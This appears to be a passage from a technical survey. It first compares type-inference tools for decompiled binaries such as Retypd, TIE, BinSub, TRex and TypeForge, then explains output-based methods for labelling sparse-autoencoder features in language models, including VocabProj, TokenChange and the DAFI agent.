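The tag records what the value is for, which a C type such as `int` does not. To the processor, a file descriptor is an ordinary 32-bit integer, and code could add one to it without an error, though this would almost never make sense. Neither the field's bits nor the load that fetches it distinguishes it from a length or an age. The only evidence that it is a file descriptor is that the code later passes it to `close`. Compilation removed the name `handle`, but the tag arguably gives an analyst more information than the name did.

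Retypd tags the field as a file descriptor because of how the code uses it, but tags the return value #SuccessZ because of where that value came from.

A person had to decide beforehand that the argument of `close` should get this tag, and Retypd only carries the tag to other values. A field that never reaches a described function gets no such tag. Retypd places its tags in a lattice, Λ, whose hundreds of elements include C type names, type names from popular programming interfaces, and any classes the analyst wants to add. Windows, for example, has separate names for handles to brushes (HBRUSH) and pens (HPEN), and a general one for graphics objects (HGDI), though all three are `void *` in C. Because Λ is a hierarchy, Retypd can treat HBRUSH and HPEN as distinct subtypes of HGDI.

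### One function, many uses

The C function `malloc` reserves memory and returns its address. One call may reserve space for a list node and another for a line of text. Smith points out that if an analysis gives `malloc` a single return type, every pointer `malloc` returns gets the capabilities of all the others. The list node would then appear to have the fields of every other structure the program creates with `malloc`.

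Retypd instead gives a function a *type scheme*, which is a type with variables that each call can fill in differently. For `malloc`, `free` (which releases memory) and `memcpy` (which copies it), the schemes are

$$\mathrm{malloc}: \forall \tau.\; \mathrm{size\_t} \to \tau*$$
$$\mathrm{free}: \forall \tau.\; \tau* \to \mathrm{void}$$
$$\mathrm{memcpy}: \forall \alpha, \beta.\; (\beta \sqsubseteq \alpha) \Rightarrow (\alpha* \times \beta* \times \mathrm{size\_t}) \to \alpha*$$

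The scheme for `memcpy` allows any two pointer types, as long as the type at the source, β, is a subtype of the type at the destination, α. C's declaration uses `void *` for all three pointers and doesn't relate the types they point to.

At each call, Retypd makes a fresh copy of the scheme's variables and marks them with the location of the call, so two uses of `malloc` don't affect each other. Copying a few famous functions by hand wouldn't be enough, because programs often wrap `malloc` in functions of their own. Retypd infers a scheme for every function it analyses. For a function that returns the second four-byte field of whatever structure it receives, the scheme is

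$$\forall \tau.\; (\tau.\mathrm{in}.\mathrm{load}.\sigma32@4 \sqsubseteq \tau.\mathrm{out}) \Rightarrow \tau$$

If a caller passes it a node from the list in `close_last`, the result gets the type of `handle`. If the caller passes a different structure, the result gets a different type.

Fresh copies also solve a problem caused by requiring subtypes and supertypes to have the same capabilities. `close_last` needs two fields, but it should accept a structure with five. At the call, Retypd can set τ to a type that has all five, so the caller's structure keeps the other three.

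### Solving the constraints and printing C

Retypd represents the solution for each value as a *sketch*, a tree whose branches are capabilities and whose nodes carry elements of Λ. In `close_last`, the branch for the input leads to a node with a load capability and fields at offsets 0 and 4. The field at offset 0, `next`, leads to another node just like it, and this repeats forever. The infinite tree has only finitely many distinct subtrees, so Retypd can store it as a finite automaton, a diagram of states and labelled arrows, in which the `next` arrow loops back.

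The constraints also have infinitely many consequences. If the first field of a τ is a τ, so is the first field of the first field, and so on. The solver turns the constraints into a *pushdown system*, an abstract machine with a current state and a stack of symbols. The type variables are states and the capabilities are stack symbols. A constraint X.u ⊑ Y.v lets the machine move from X to Y while replacing u on top of the stack with v. One type must be a subtype of another exactly when the machine can get from the first type's configuration to the second's. The logician Büchi proved a result which guarantees that a finite automaton can represent all of these subtype relations.

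In the worst case, the time to build that automaton grows with the cube of the number of constraints, and each instruction produces about one constraint. Retypd limits this time by solving one function at a time. It starts with functions that call no others and reduces each to a short scheme that contains only its inputs and outputs, global variables, and known types. It then uses these schemes when solving the functions' callers. In tests on programs of 2,000 to 840,000 instructions, running time grew as the number of instructions to the power 1.098, which is almost linear.

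Noonan and colleagues prove that the tree part of a solution always exists. Only the elements of Λ can conflict, for instance when the constraints make one tag a subtype of an unrelated one. Real programs regularly produce such conflicts. Some save memory in a doubly linked list by combining the previous and next addresses into a single number. The game Quake 3 treats the bits of a floating-point number as an integer to quickly compute one divided by its square root. Retypd leaves these conflicts until the end, when it can combine the incompatible types in a C union, a type that allows several readings of the same memory.

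Retypd uses heuristics for this last step, from sketches to C, because C types can't represent most of what a sketch contains. It marks a pointer parameter `const` if the function loads through it but doesn't store through it. When a scheme is more general than an analyst would find useful, Retypd narrows it to the most specific version that fits all the calls it found. For example, if a function could read a field from any structure but the program only passes it one, Retypd gives the parameter that structure's type. Because Retypd makes these guesses in a separate step, a bad guess changes what the analyst sees but not the inferred constraints.

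### How accurate is Retypd?

Noonan and colleagues ran Retypd on 160 optimised 32-bit x86 binaries for Linux and Windows, including an email server, a drawing program and Python 2.1. They took the declared types from a second copy of each program that included debugging information. The table uses TIE's measures, where a smaller distance from the declared type and a smaller interval are better.

| System | Test programs | Distance | Interval size | Conservative |
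|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retypd | all 160 binaries | 0.54 | 1.20 | 95% |
| Retypd | 107 coreutils programs | 0.51 | 1.19 | 98% |
| TIE | coreutils | 1.58 | 2.0 | 94% |
| SecondWrite | SPEC2006 programs | 1.70 | 1.7 | 96% |

SPEC2006 is a standard collection of larger programs. The table isn't a controlled comparison, because the figures for TIE and SecondWrite come from the papers on those systems, which used other test sets. The coreutils rows are the closest to a controlled comparison, and there Retypd's average distance is about a third of TIE's. On the SPEC2006 programs, Retypd was slightly less conservative than SecondWrite (94% against 96%) but recovered pointers to pointers and similar chains more accurately (91% against 73%). The reported gap in distance is probably too large for the choice of programs to explain all of it.

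Coreutils is also a weaker test than the number of programs suggests, because the compiler copies routines from a shared library into each one. This shared code makes up over 80% of `tail`, which prints the end of a file, and over 99% of `yes`, which prints one line repeatedly. Each family of related programs therefore counts as a single data point in Retypd's overall averages.

Retypd recovered 98% of the `const` annotations that programmers had written on parameters. It also added `const` to many other parameters. We can't tell from this test how many of those were right, because programmers often leave `const` out where it would be correct. A tool that put `const` on every pointer would score 100% on this measure, so the 98% shows only that Retypd rarely misses an annotation.

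### A simpler solver

Retypd has been hard to reproduce. *TRex* (Bosamiya, Woo and Parno, 2025), a paper on a newer system, reports that other GrammaTech employees who tried called it a "powerful system but difficult to understand". Smith adds that the solver is slow on large functions and on functions with many calls, since every call adds its own copy of a type scheme.

His system, BinSub, keeps Retypd's main features but replaces the pushdown system with a method from type inference for the programming language ML. BinSub stores a list of lower bounds and a list of upper bounds for every type variable. When it adds an upper bound to a variable, it makes each of the variable's lower bounds a subtype of the new bound, and it repeats this for any other variables whose bounds change as a result. In Smith's example, a loop adds one to a number in a linked list and stores the result back. The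 addition gives the result a lower bound of int32, which passes through the store to the field and then to the value the loop loads from that field. BinSub recovers the recursive list type from these steps.

BinSub produces a final type by replacing a variable with its lower bounds where it stands for an output and with its upper bounds where it stands for an input. The type of a function's return value therefore depends on where the value comes from, while the types of its parameters depend on how the function uses them.

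Smith tested BinSub against Typehoon, an implementation of Retypd's solver in the open-source analysis framework angr, using the same constraints for both. On the 1,568 functions that both finished, the average distance was 1.67 for BinSub and 1.68 for Typehoon, and the average time was 0.024 seconds against 1.51, a 63-fold difference. BinSub exceeded the one-minute limit on 43 functions and Typehoon on 161. Averaged function by function, BinSub reduced the time by 87% to 88%, or roughly eightfold, so the 63-fold figure probably reflects a minority of functions on which Typehoon is extremely slow.

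These distances are about three times the 0.54 that Noonan and colleagues reported. The test programs, processors and lattice were different, and Smith changed the distance formula. A distance means little outside the test that produced it, so the gap doesn't show that the original result was wrong.

### Newer tools

TIE, Retypd and BinSub all derive types from fixed rules, so misleading evidence counts as much as sound evidence. *OSPREY* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues) attaches probabilities instead. In its example, the compiled code copies a structure with two 64-bit fields by loading all 128 bits into a register with one instruction and storing them with another. IDA Pro has a rule that such a pair moves floating-point data, and it concludes that the memory might hold an array or a single 128-bit value. OSPREY weighs this against other hints, such as code elsewhere that reads the fields one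 at a time, and favours the structure. Its precision was 20 to 57 percentage points higher than that of IDA, Ghidra, angr and Howard, and its recall (the share of true variables it found) was 12 to 51 points higher.

TRex goes further than Retypd in describing values by what code does with them. Its *structural types* list individual operations, such as 32-bit addition or signed division, as well as sizes, neighbouring fields and what a pointer leads to. Bosamiya and colleagues give the example of a value that the code only adds to another 64-bit value. Calling it a signed integer would wrongly imply that the code can't use it as an address, while calling it "64 bits of unknown type" would lose the fact that the code adds to it. TRex keeps the list of operations until the end and then looks for the smallest set of C types that allows them all. Bosamiya and colleagues prove that finding this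 set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. TRex therefore starts with all the C types and repeatedly removes the broadest unnecessary one until every remaining type is needed. Structural types can't record purposes such as #FileDescriptor.

TRex also leaves out polymorphism. Bosamiya and colleagues found it useful only in a few toy examples, because optimising compilers tend to produce separate code for separate types. But Noonan and colleagues found that most programs define or use functions that work on several types. Part of the disagreement may come from TRex analysing each function separately, which prevents a shared type for `malloc` from spreading between functions as it would in Retypd. Noonan and colleagues don't report Retypd's accuracy without polymorphism, which would help to settle the question.

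TRex produced better types than Ghidra on 123 of 125 programs, with an average score 23.25% higher. Ghidra's score was 17.68% above a trivial baseline. The score is new and rewards types an analyst would find useful instead of exact agreement with the source code, so it isn't directly comparable to the distances above.

In *TypeForge*, Wang, Liang and colleagues focus on *composite types*, which are structures, unions and pointers to them. They report that IDA Pro recovers only 6% of these correctly. TypeForge first collects the offsets and sizes of the fields that a program accesses, then generates every declaration that fits. For example, the same accesses might fit ten separate variables or an array of five small structures. TypeForge decompiles the program with each candidate, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, compares the results in pairs and chooses the more readable one. Each comparison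 runs three times, and a candidate drops out after two losses.

Wang and colleagues compared TypeForge with four other systems on coreutils. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number.

| System | Finding composite types | Recovering field layout |
|---|---|---|
| DIRTY | 46.2% | 7.6% |
| OSPREY | 28.9% | 86.9% |
| TYGR | 49.3% | 9.1% |
| ReSym | not reported | 49.0% |
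| TypeForge | 81.7% | 88.2% |

TypeForge recovers layouts only slightly better than OSPREY, but it needed less than 4% of OSPREY's time. In a broader test that included larger programs, its layout score fell from 89.4% without compiler optimisation to 46.4% at the highest level. The drop came from recall, as TypeForge missed more than two thirds of the fields at that level. Precision stayed above 93% throughout, so most of the fields it reports are correct. The language model can only choose among declarations that fit the accesses, which limits the harm from a bad choice. A wrong declaration can still read well, so readable code is weaker evidence than behaviour.

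DIRTY, TYGR and ReSym all rely on machine learning. DIRTY predicts types that it saw in training and does poorly on types that a program defines itself. *TYGR* uses a graph neural network and reports at least 26.1% better overall accuracy than earlier work. Its layout score above is low because it can recover the fields of a structure on the stack but not those of a structure behind a pointer, which is the usual case. *Beyond the Edge of Function* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) also uses graph neural networks to recover variable types.

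Bosamiya and colleagues object that learned predictions carry no guarantee on programs unlike the training data. Analysts mostly work on programs whose source code they don't have, and malware writers have a reason to make theirs unusual. Attaching a confidence score to each prediction partly answers this objection, because an analyst or an automated system can then ignore the doubtful ones. *Practical Type Inference* (Seidel, Thomas and Rieck, 2026) does this in XTRIDE, which recovers structures and function signatures from n-grams (short runs of neighbouring symbols) and is designed to process large numbers of programs quickly.

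## When do a value's uses contradict its declared type?

Tests of TIE, Retypd and most later tools treat the programmer's declared type as correct. But code sometimes uses a value in ways that don't fit its declared type, and sometimes the instruction that produced a value suggests one type while later instructions suggest another. Noonan and colleagues found that programmers and compilers both cause such conflicts frequently, so they designed Retypd to produce useful types even when the constraints contradict each other.

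### The programmer declared the wrong type

Lee and colleagues traced one of TIE's wrong bounds to a type error in `getlimits`, a coreutils program. Its function `decimal_ascii_add` stores the unsigned result of `strlen` in a signed integer. C allows this, and because both types are 32 bits wide on this machine, the compiler only has to copy the bits, which doesn't show the change of type.

TIE treats both the call and the copy as equalities, so by its rules the variable gets the interval [uint32, uint32]. The declared type, int32, lies outside that interval, at the maximum distance of 4. Retypd would treat the return type of `strlen` as a lower bound on the variable's type. If later code passes the variable to a function that expects an `int`, `int` becomes an upper bound. Unless Retypd's lattice puts the return type below `int`, the two bounds conflict, and Retypd could print a union of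 both.

The conflict here is between two declarations of the same number, not between a declaration and the program's behaviour, because TIE's evidence is the declaration of `strlen` in the library's header file. The program works unless the text is more than two billion characters long, since any shorter length fits in a signed 32-bit integer. An analyst looking for overflow bugs would still want to know about the mismatch, but labelling the number `int` or `unsigned int` would not reveal it.

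### The declaration is a placeholder

Miranda is a Windows chat client that gets much of its functionality from plugins. Most of its features are "service functions", which all have the signature `int ServiceProc(WPARAM, LPARAM)`. WPARAM and LPARAM are Windows types for generic values, so an LPARAM can be a pointer in one place and an integer or a set of flags in another. Each service function starts by casting its two parameters to the types it needs.

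Suppose one of these functions casts its LPARAM to a pointer to a structure and reads two fields. Its callers must pass the address of such a structure, or the function would fail. The value's source and uses therefore match, and only its declared type differs. Retypd would infer a load capability and two fields for the parameter, then print its type as a pointer to a structure. TIE's load rule would also type it as a pointer.

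For an analyst, the pointer is the better answer, because it shows what the function expects. The test would count it as an error, and in TIE's lattice a pointer and an integer are at the maximum distance from each other. Noonan and colleagues say this kind of failure is common in type-unsafe source code, so Retypd's average distance of 0.54 partly reflects the test programs' declarations. They don't report how much of the distance comes from such cases.

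Retypd's lattice partly solves this problem. If the lattice places more specific types below LPARAM, inferring one of them refines the declared type instead of contradicting it.

### The compiler reuses a value

Some conflicts don't exist in the source code. For example, when compiling the call `f(0, NULL)`, a compiler may push the same zero from `eax` twice, once as an integer and once as a null pointer to text. This saves space, because pushing a register takes one byte of machine code, while pushing a constant zero can take five.

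TIE's equalities force its solver to drop a constraint here, possibly the useful one. If the solver has already typed the text parameter as int32, it will drop the evidence from inside `f` that the parameter is a pointer. Retypd's subtype constraints keep the two parameters' types separate. Noonan and colleagues say that `eax` here is more like a constant written in the code than a value that needs a type.

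Their other example is a function, `get_T`, that calls `get_S` to obtain a pointer to a structure of type S. If the pointer is null, `get_T` returns null. Otherwise it passes the pointer to `S2T` and returns the result, a pointer to a structure of type T. Functions on this processor return their result in `eax`. When `get_S` returns null, `eax` already contains the zero that `get_T` has to return, so the compiled code jumps straight to the end. `get_T`'s return value can therefore come from `S2T` or from `get_S`, and a simple analysis would wrongly connect the types S and T.

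TIE merges the two incoming values at the end of the function. If each value's type is a subtype of the merged value's type, as the usual rule for merges requires, the return type must cover pointers to both structures, which makes its interval less informative. Retypd uses *trace partitioning*, an analysis that tracks facts from different paths through a function separately, so it can determine that the value from `get_S` is always null when it reaches the end.

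Retypd also ignores `test eax, eax`, the instruction that tests a pointer for null. The instruction computes a bitwise AND and discards the result, so counting it as evidence would make the pointer look like an integer.

When a compiler reuses a stack slot for an unrelated value, TIE reports a union of the types it found at that address. The union correctly describes the address, but no variable in the source code had that type.

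### The code reinterprets the bits

Programmers sometimes deliberately treat a value as a type other than its declared one. A hash function, which turns data into a number for fast lookup, typically treats its input as a plain block of bits. Some programs store a flag in the low bits of a pointer, for instance to mark whether a delayed computation has already run.

Retypd treats most bit operations as taking and producing integers, but it makes an exception for the OR that sets a flag in a pointer's lowest bit and the AND that clears it. It therefore reports such a value as a pointer, with no conflict. A less familiar bit trick would make a pointer look like an integer too.

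In Quake 3's fast inverse square root, calls to known library functions and the use of floating-point registers suggest that a value is a floating-point number, but integer arithmetic on the same bits suggests that it is an integer. When Retypd prints a C type, it merges types only where one is a subtype of another, so here it would print a union of a floating-point type and an integer type.

TIE has no floating-point type, so it could only record the integer evidence and wouldn't detect the conflict. It can represent some similar conflicts. For example, when the members of a C union share a stack slot, Lee and colleagues say one bound can be ⊥, which marks a contradiction, and the other can be a union.

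Both labels are correct for the number in Quake 3's routine. The declared type describes what the caller passes in, and the integer type describes how the routine computes its answer. An analyst who had only one label would find the code hard to follow.

### The code hardly uses the value

Sometimes a value's uses are consistent with its declared type but provide too little evidence to recover it. If a program loads a variable into `eax` and never uses the value, TIE infers the interval [⊥, reg32] and reports reg32, because the code shows only the size. A declared `int` lies inside the interval, so the answer is conservative, but its distance from `int` is 2. Retypd would find no capabilities and no tags, which would leave its bounds as wide as the lattice allows.

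Guessing can make a tool more accurate here. Hex-Rays appears to default to `int`, which is right whenever the programmer wrote `int`, but REWARDS lost accuracy by guessing unsigned integers.

Bosamiya and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tested TRex on a function that walks to the end of a linked list and returns the number stored there. The source code declares the number as `int`, but the code does nothing that depends on its sign. The only operation TRex detected on it was a zero-extension, which widens a value by filling the extra bits with zeros, so TRex printed `uint32_t`. TRex normally infers types from behaviour, but it has an option to guess a signed type in such cases, because C programmers often write `int` when the sign doesn't matter.

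### The case for behaviour

Bosamiya and colleagues argue that a decompiler shouldn't try to recover declared types at all. They start with a proof that no tool can always succeed. Write $[S]$ for the binary that a compiler produces from source code $S$, and $\gamma(S, v)$ for the declared type of variable $v$. Suppose two different programs satisfy

$$[S_1] = [S_2] \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma(S_1, v) \neq \gamma(S_2, v)$$

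A tool that sees only the binary must give the same answer for both programs, so it is wrong about at least one.

It is easy to construct pairs of functions with different source code that compile to the same instructions. With GCC 13.2 at a common optimisation level, a function that flips all the bits of an 8-bit unsigned number compiles to the same instructions as one that does this to a 32-bit signed number. Two separate local integers can compile to the same code as a structure with two integer fields. A loop that adds one to a number *n* times, starting from *n*, compiles to the same code as `n * 2`. Evidence from a function's callers would distinguish some of these pairs, but Bosamiya and colleagues point out that one can construct similar examples for whole programs.

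Bosamiya and colleagues also argue that someone who reverse engineers a program usually wants to know what the code does with a value and how to interact with it. A type that allows every observed operation provides this information, even if the programmer declared a different type. Bosamiya and colleagues also suspect that trying to recover declared types leads tools to accumulate special rules for particular compilers.

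The proof is correct, but it only rules out a tool that is always right, and leaves open how often a good guess would succeed. Programmers don't choose types at random. If nearly everyone who writes a certain kind of code declares an `int`, a tool can answer `int` for that code and be right nearly every time.

### The case for the declared type

The model in *Beyond the Edge of Function* also learns from behaviour, but it is meant to predict the types the programmer wrote. It chooses each variable's type from a fixed list, based on how the code uses the variable. Li and colleagues then feed the chosen types back into the decompiler to make its output easier to read.

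*Idioms* (2025) trains language models to predict a function's source code together with the definitions of the types the function uses, and its motivating example shows why this might be worth doing. The function in the example handles a structure that represents a time, which an ordinary decompiler displays as an array of integers. The array can be consistent with everything the function does, because the structure's fields are integers, but a reader who sees only the array has to work out that the numbers are hours and minutes. LLM4Decompile, an earlier language-model decompiler, also produced code with no obvious sign that the function dealt with times.

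This is a good objection to using behaviour alone. Retypd's tags recover this kind of meaning only for values that reach a known library function, but a model trained on a lot of source code may recognise a time structure from its layout and the arithmetic around it.

The limits come from the training data. A model that chooses from a list can't name a structure that only one program defines, and *Idioms* reports that user-defined types are widespread in real code. DIRTY has this problem even with a list of 48,888 types. ReSym, a 2024 system built on fine-tuned language models, isn't restricted to a list, but its reported accuracy roughly halved on functions outside its training set.

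### Testing the two approaches

Bosamiya and colleagues compared TRex with ReSym and Ghidra. They used the programs' declared types as the reference, despite their own argument, and accept that this makes any score approximate. Precision and recall in the table count only exact matches with the declared type. The mean score gives partial credit. For this comparison, any variable that a tool left without a type is treated as if only its size were known.

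| Tool | Precision, coreutils | Recall, coreutils | Mean score, coreutils | Mean score, SPEC2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 0.09 | 0.98 | 3.02 | 3.60 |
| ReSym | 0.42 | 0.20 | 3.68 | 3.99 |
| TRex | 0.21 | 0.92 | 3.82 | 3.95 |

On coreutils, ReSym's answers were exact matches for the declared type twice as often as TRex's, but it typed far fewer variables, and those may have been the easier ones. Its low recall is hard to interpret because ReSym's developers couldn't share part of their code, so Bosamiya and colleagues wrote a replacement, and many variables lost their types when matching the decompiler's variables to memory locations failed. The mean scores are close, and ReSym is slightly ahead on SPEC2006. Neither approach is clearly better on this evidence.

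A smaller experiment favours TRex more strongly. ReSym reads decompiled code, including its variable names. Bosamiya and colleagues replaced the names in the linked-list function with random ones 100 times, which doesn't change what the code does. They did this for two layouts of the list's records.

| ReSym's answer | Pointer field first | Number field first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct structure | 32% | 2% |
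| Valid C type, but wrong | 38% | 36% |
| No reasonable C equivalent | 30% | 62% |

TRex doesn't read variable names, so its answer can't change when analysts rename variables, which they do all the time as they work. One short function is weak evidence about ReSym's average accuracy, but the experiment shows that a user can't easily tell when to trust ReSym.

The choice of score also affects how much each kind of conflict matters. When the declared type is `uint64_t`, TRex's scale gives 6 points for inferring it exactly, 5 for inferring the signed version and 1 for inferring a pointer. A mistake about sign, like the one in `getlimits`, loses one point on this scale but gets the worst possible score on TIE's. A tool that correctly finds a pointer behind Miranda's LPARAM would score badly on both.

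### Which type should an analyst see?

The behavioural type is the better label when the code clearly uses a value in a way that its declaration hides, as in Miranda, because an analyst who trusted the declaration would miss what the function needs. Someone writing a new plugin should still use the declared type, since the plugin has to match the declared signature.

When the compiler uses the same zero for two parameters of different types, both declared types are right and the conflict is an accident of compilation. A tool should keep that conflict from affecting other types. When a programmer reinterprets bits deliberately, or declares a length as signed, the most useful output keeps both types, because the analyst needs to understand the conflict.

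Learned predictions are most useful when the code hardly uses a value, or uses it in a way that fits many declarations. They are less risky if the tool rejects any prediction that the observed operations rule out and marks the rest as guesses. TypeForge already limits its language model's choices in a somewhat similar way. Bosamiya and colleagues also suggest using learned models to supply readable names for the structures that TRex finds.

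## How is a network feature labelled by its effect on the output?

In both the usual input method and the newer output methods, a researcher first collects evidence about a feature, normally a list of texts or tokens. A separate language model, the *explainer*, then turns the list into a short description. The methods differ mainly in the evidence used.

*MaxAct* runs the model over a large body of writing and records how strongly each feature activates on each token. For each feature it keeps the passages with the highest activations, sometimes with a few weaker ones, and the explainer summarises what they have in common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took most of their MaxAct labels from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature data, where the explainer is given the five strongest passages as a list of tokens and activations. The labels depend on the texts used, and a feature that never activates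 on them gets no label. This happened to as many as 29% of the features in some SAEs for Gemma-2.

### VocabProj

*VocabProj* uses the model's weights and doesn't run the model on any text. It takes the vector $v_f$ that a feature adds to the residual stream (for an SAE feature, the decoder vector), treats it as if it were the model's final vector, and computes a score for each token in the vocabulary:

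$$w = W_U \, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

The feature should promote the 50 highest-scoring tokens most and suppress the 50 lowest-scoring tokens most. The explainer receives these tokens and writes one sentence about their common theme.

The calculation draws on two older ideas. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist described the *logit lens*, which applies the output matrix to the residual stream partway through a model to see which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed that a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately, act as *key-value memories*. A neuron's key is the input pattern that activates it, and its value is the vector it then adds. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog post about the VocabProj paper, applies this view to features in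 general. For example, a feature's key might be dangerous requests, and its value a push towards refusing.

The post gives an example from layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B. The feature activates most strongly on "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening", and MaxAct labels it "References to political events and milestones". VocabProj finds the tokens "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year", so its label is about measuring time. Together, the two labels suggest the feature helps the model write phrases such as "election year".

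An SAE feature also has an encoder vector, and a model has an input matrix that turns tokens into vectors. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried all four combinations of vector and matrix and chose the decoder vector with the output matrix. They based this choice on how well the labels predicted which texts activate a feature, which is an odd test for an output method. The output matrix also did only slightly better than the input matrix in all three models.

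### TokenChange

*TokenChange* runs the model twice and compares the results. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and recorded every token's logit at every position. They then ran the same prompts with the feature clamped, meaning held at a fixed high value $m$, and recorded the logits again. For each token $t$ in the vocabulary, TokenChange computes the average change over all prompts and positions:

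$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \left( z_t^{(j)}[\text{clamped}] - z_t^{(j)}[\text{normal}] \right)$$

$N$ is the number of positions, here 1,024. The explainer receives the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call VocabProj correlative and TokenChange causal, because only TokenChange intervenes in the model. It clamps the feature, and the resulting change in the logits includes the responses of every later layer.

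Both methods need far less computation than MaxAct to label one feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also estimate the number of operations needed to label every neuron in the feed-forward layers of Gemma-2-2B, at about $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ for MaxAct, $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ for VocabProj and $9.9 \times 10^{13}$ for TokenChange. The TokenChange figure looks much too low. Their MaxAct estimate works out at about 12 billion operations per token, or $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ for one run over 1,024 tokens, so their TokenChange total covers only eight runs. TokenChange needs a separate run for each of the roughly 240,000 neurons, whereas MaxAct records all the features in a single pass over its texts. By this arithmetic, TokenChange needs less computation than MaxAct for up to about 3,000 features and more beyond that.

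### A worked example

Suppose a model's residual stream has only three numbers and its vocabulary has three words. The output matrix has the rows

- cute: (2, 0, 1)
- fierce: (−1, 1, 0)
- kitten: (1, 0, 0)

The feature's vector is (1, 0, 1). Ignoring normalisation, VocabProj takes the dot product of this vector with each row. The score for "cute" is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, the score for "fierce" is −1, and the score for "kitten" is 1. An explainer would probably write something like "affectionate words about pets" and might add that the feature suppresses "fierce".

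If a later layer responds to the feature by writing (0, 2, 0) into the residual stream, clamping the feature at 1 changes the final vector by (1, 0, 1) + (0, 2, 0) = (1, 2, 1). TokenChange therefore gives different scores.

| Word | VocabProj | TokenChange |
|---|---|---|
| cute | 3 | 3 |
| fierce | −1 | 1 |
| kitten | 1 | 1 |

The feature itself pushes "fierce" down, but a later layer pushes it up, so the feature ends up promoting the word. VocabProj gets the sign wrong because it leaves out everything between the feature and the output. TokenChange gets the sign right, but its value of 1 doesn't show that a later layer reversed the feature's direct effect. If a researcher edited that layer, the label would no longer hold.

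TokenChange can also give the wrong label because it averages over prompts. Suppose the later layer responds only in texts about animals, and one prompt in ten is about animals. The average change for "fierce" is then −1 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.8, so TokenChange also labels the feature as suppressing "fierce". But if the feature normally activates in texts about animals, it usually promotes the word.

Both problems matter more for features in early layers, because more layers follow them. Liu and colleagues found that in shallow layers the tokens from VocabProj often resemble the tokens that activate the feature, while in deep layers they are closer to the real effect of steering. Results from Liu and Deng help to explain this. They measured the share of SAE features whose top ten VocabProj tokens formed a tight cluster, such as "perfect", "perfection" and "flawless". In Gemma-2 this share was high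 in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again at the end. In Llama-3.1-8B it was near zero at first and rose to over 50% in the final layer.

Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, while Llama-3.1-8B uses two. An early Gemma feature that activates on a word may have a vector close to that word's input vector, and VocabProj would then list that word as one the feature promotes. A clear VocabProj label in an early Gemma layer may therefore just repeat the input label.

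For features with a tight cluster, Liu and Deng also checked that the projection matters when the model runs. They set each feature to zero on the text that activated it most and measured the change in the logit of the feature's top token. The change was larger than for a comparison feature of similar size in 88% to 100% of pairs. This is good evidence that these features affect the tokens VocabProj lists. But the test measured only the size of the change, not its direction, so it can't rule out reversals like the one for "fierce".

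### Choices that change the label

A researcher has to choose the value at which to clamp the feature. In the worked example, suppose the later layer writes (0, 6, 0), but only when the feature's value is above 3. Then "fierce" changes by −1 with the feature at 1, and by −4 + 6 = 2 with the feature at 4. Each result is correct for its clamp value, so an output label should include that value. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give no value of $m$ for TokenChange.

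They give more detail about the texts they generated to test their labels. For these, they set the clamp by how far it moved the model's next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. They used targets of 0.25 and 0.5, with a positive and a negative clamp for each. When they raised the target to 1, a feature labelled "purchasing activities" made the model write little except the word "purchase". The negative clamps put SAE features in a state that never occurs in normal use, because the SAEs they used give only zero or positive activations.

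The choice of prompts and positions matters because a feature's effect depends on what else is in the residual stream. TokenChange weights all positions equally, including ones where the next word is almost certain and ones where the feature would never activate. Because the prompts are random, a researcher doesn't need to know what activates the feature, so TokenChange can label features for which MaxAct found no texts.

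The explainer's instructions can remove information too. The VocabProj prompt describes its input as a list of tokens related to a vector, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate promoted tokens from suppressed ones. In the worked example, a reader given "cute", "kitten" and "fierce" in one list could reasonably label the feature "words about animals". Under the same prompt, the explainer must not mention that words come from several languages and must treat symbols and programming terms as possible noise. This makes sense for most lists, but it would hide the role of a feature that switches the model into French or opens a block of code.

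Some features have no good description in words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of positional features, which depend on where a token is in the text. VocabProj and TokenChange always return a list of tokens, even for these features, and an explainer that has to name a theme may name one that isn't there.

They also combined the methods in three ways. In the first, the explainer receives the activating texts and the promoted tokens together and writes a single description of what triggers the feature and what it does. The second puts the separate descriptions side by side. The third, in which a language model merges the finished descriptions into one, did worse than the other two.

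### An agent that tests both ends

Liu and colleagues (September 2026) built DAFI, an agent that writes an input description and an output description of each SAE feature, and a *functional* description that connects the two. For example, one feature in layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B activates on trucks and promotes "load", "freight" and "sleeper". DAFI's functional description says that mentions of vehicles evoke transport roles and types.

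DAFI first gathers evidence about which inputs activate the feature. It can take activating passages from Neuronpedia or use short-context probing, which places each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary into a very short text and records which ones activate the feature. If none do, the agent can change the text. For one feature in layer 18, no token activated it alone, but 39 did when the agent put "Despite" in front, including "soundness" and "flawless".

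The agent then changes the feature's value in texts that already activate it, by default at the token where the activation is highest. It uses at most five texts and keeps the 30 largest increases and the 30 largest decreases in the logits. Using texts that activate the feature avoids the problem in the worked example, where averaging over random prompts hides an effect that occurs only in texts about animals. If the result is unclear, the agent can also adjust the strength and position of the change and the surrounding text.

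A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes the descriptions and also judges which tokens an output description covers. The output score is

$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\text{increases covered} - \text{decreases covered}}{\text{total increases}}$$

where each term is a sum of logit changes. In the worked example without the later layer, the total increase is 3 + 1 = 4. The label "affectionate adjectives" covers only "cute" and scores 3/4. The label "adjectives for animals" also covers the suppressed word "fierce", so it scores (3 − 1)/4 = 1/2. Liu and colleagues added the subtraction after their first version, which counted only promoted tokens, gave high scores to very broad labels.

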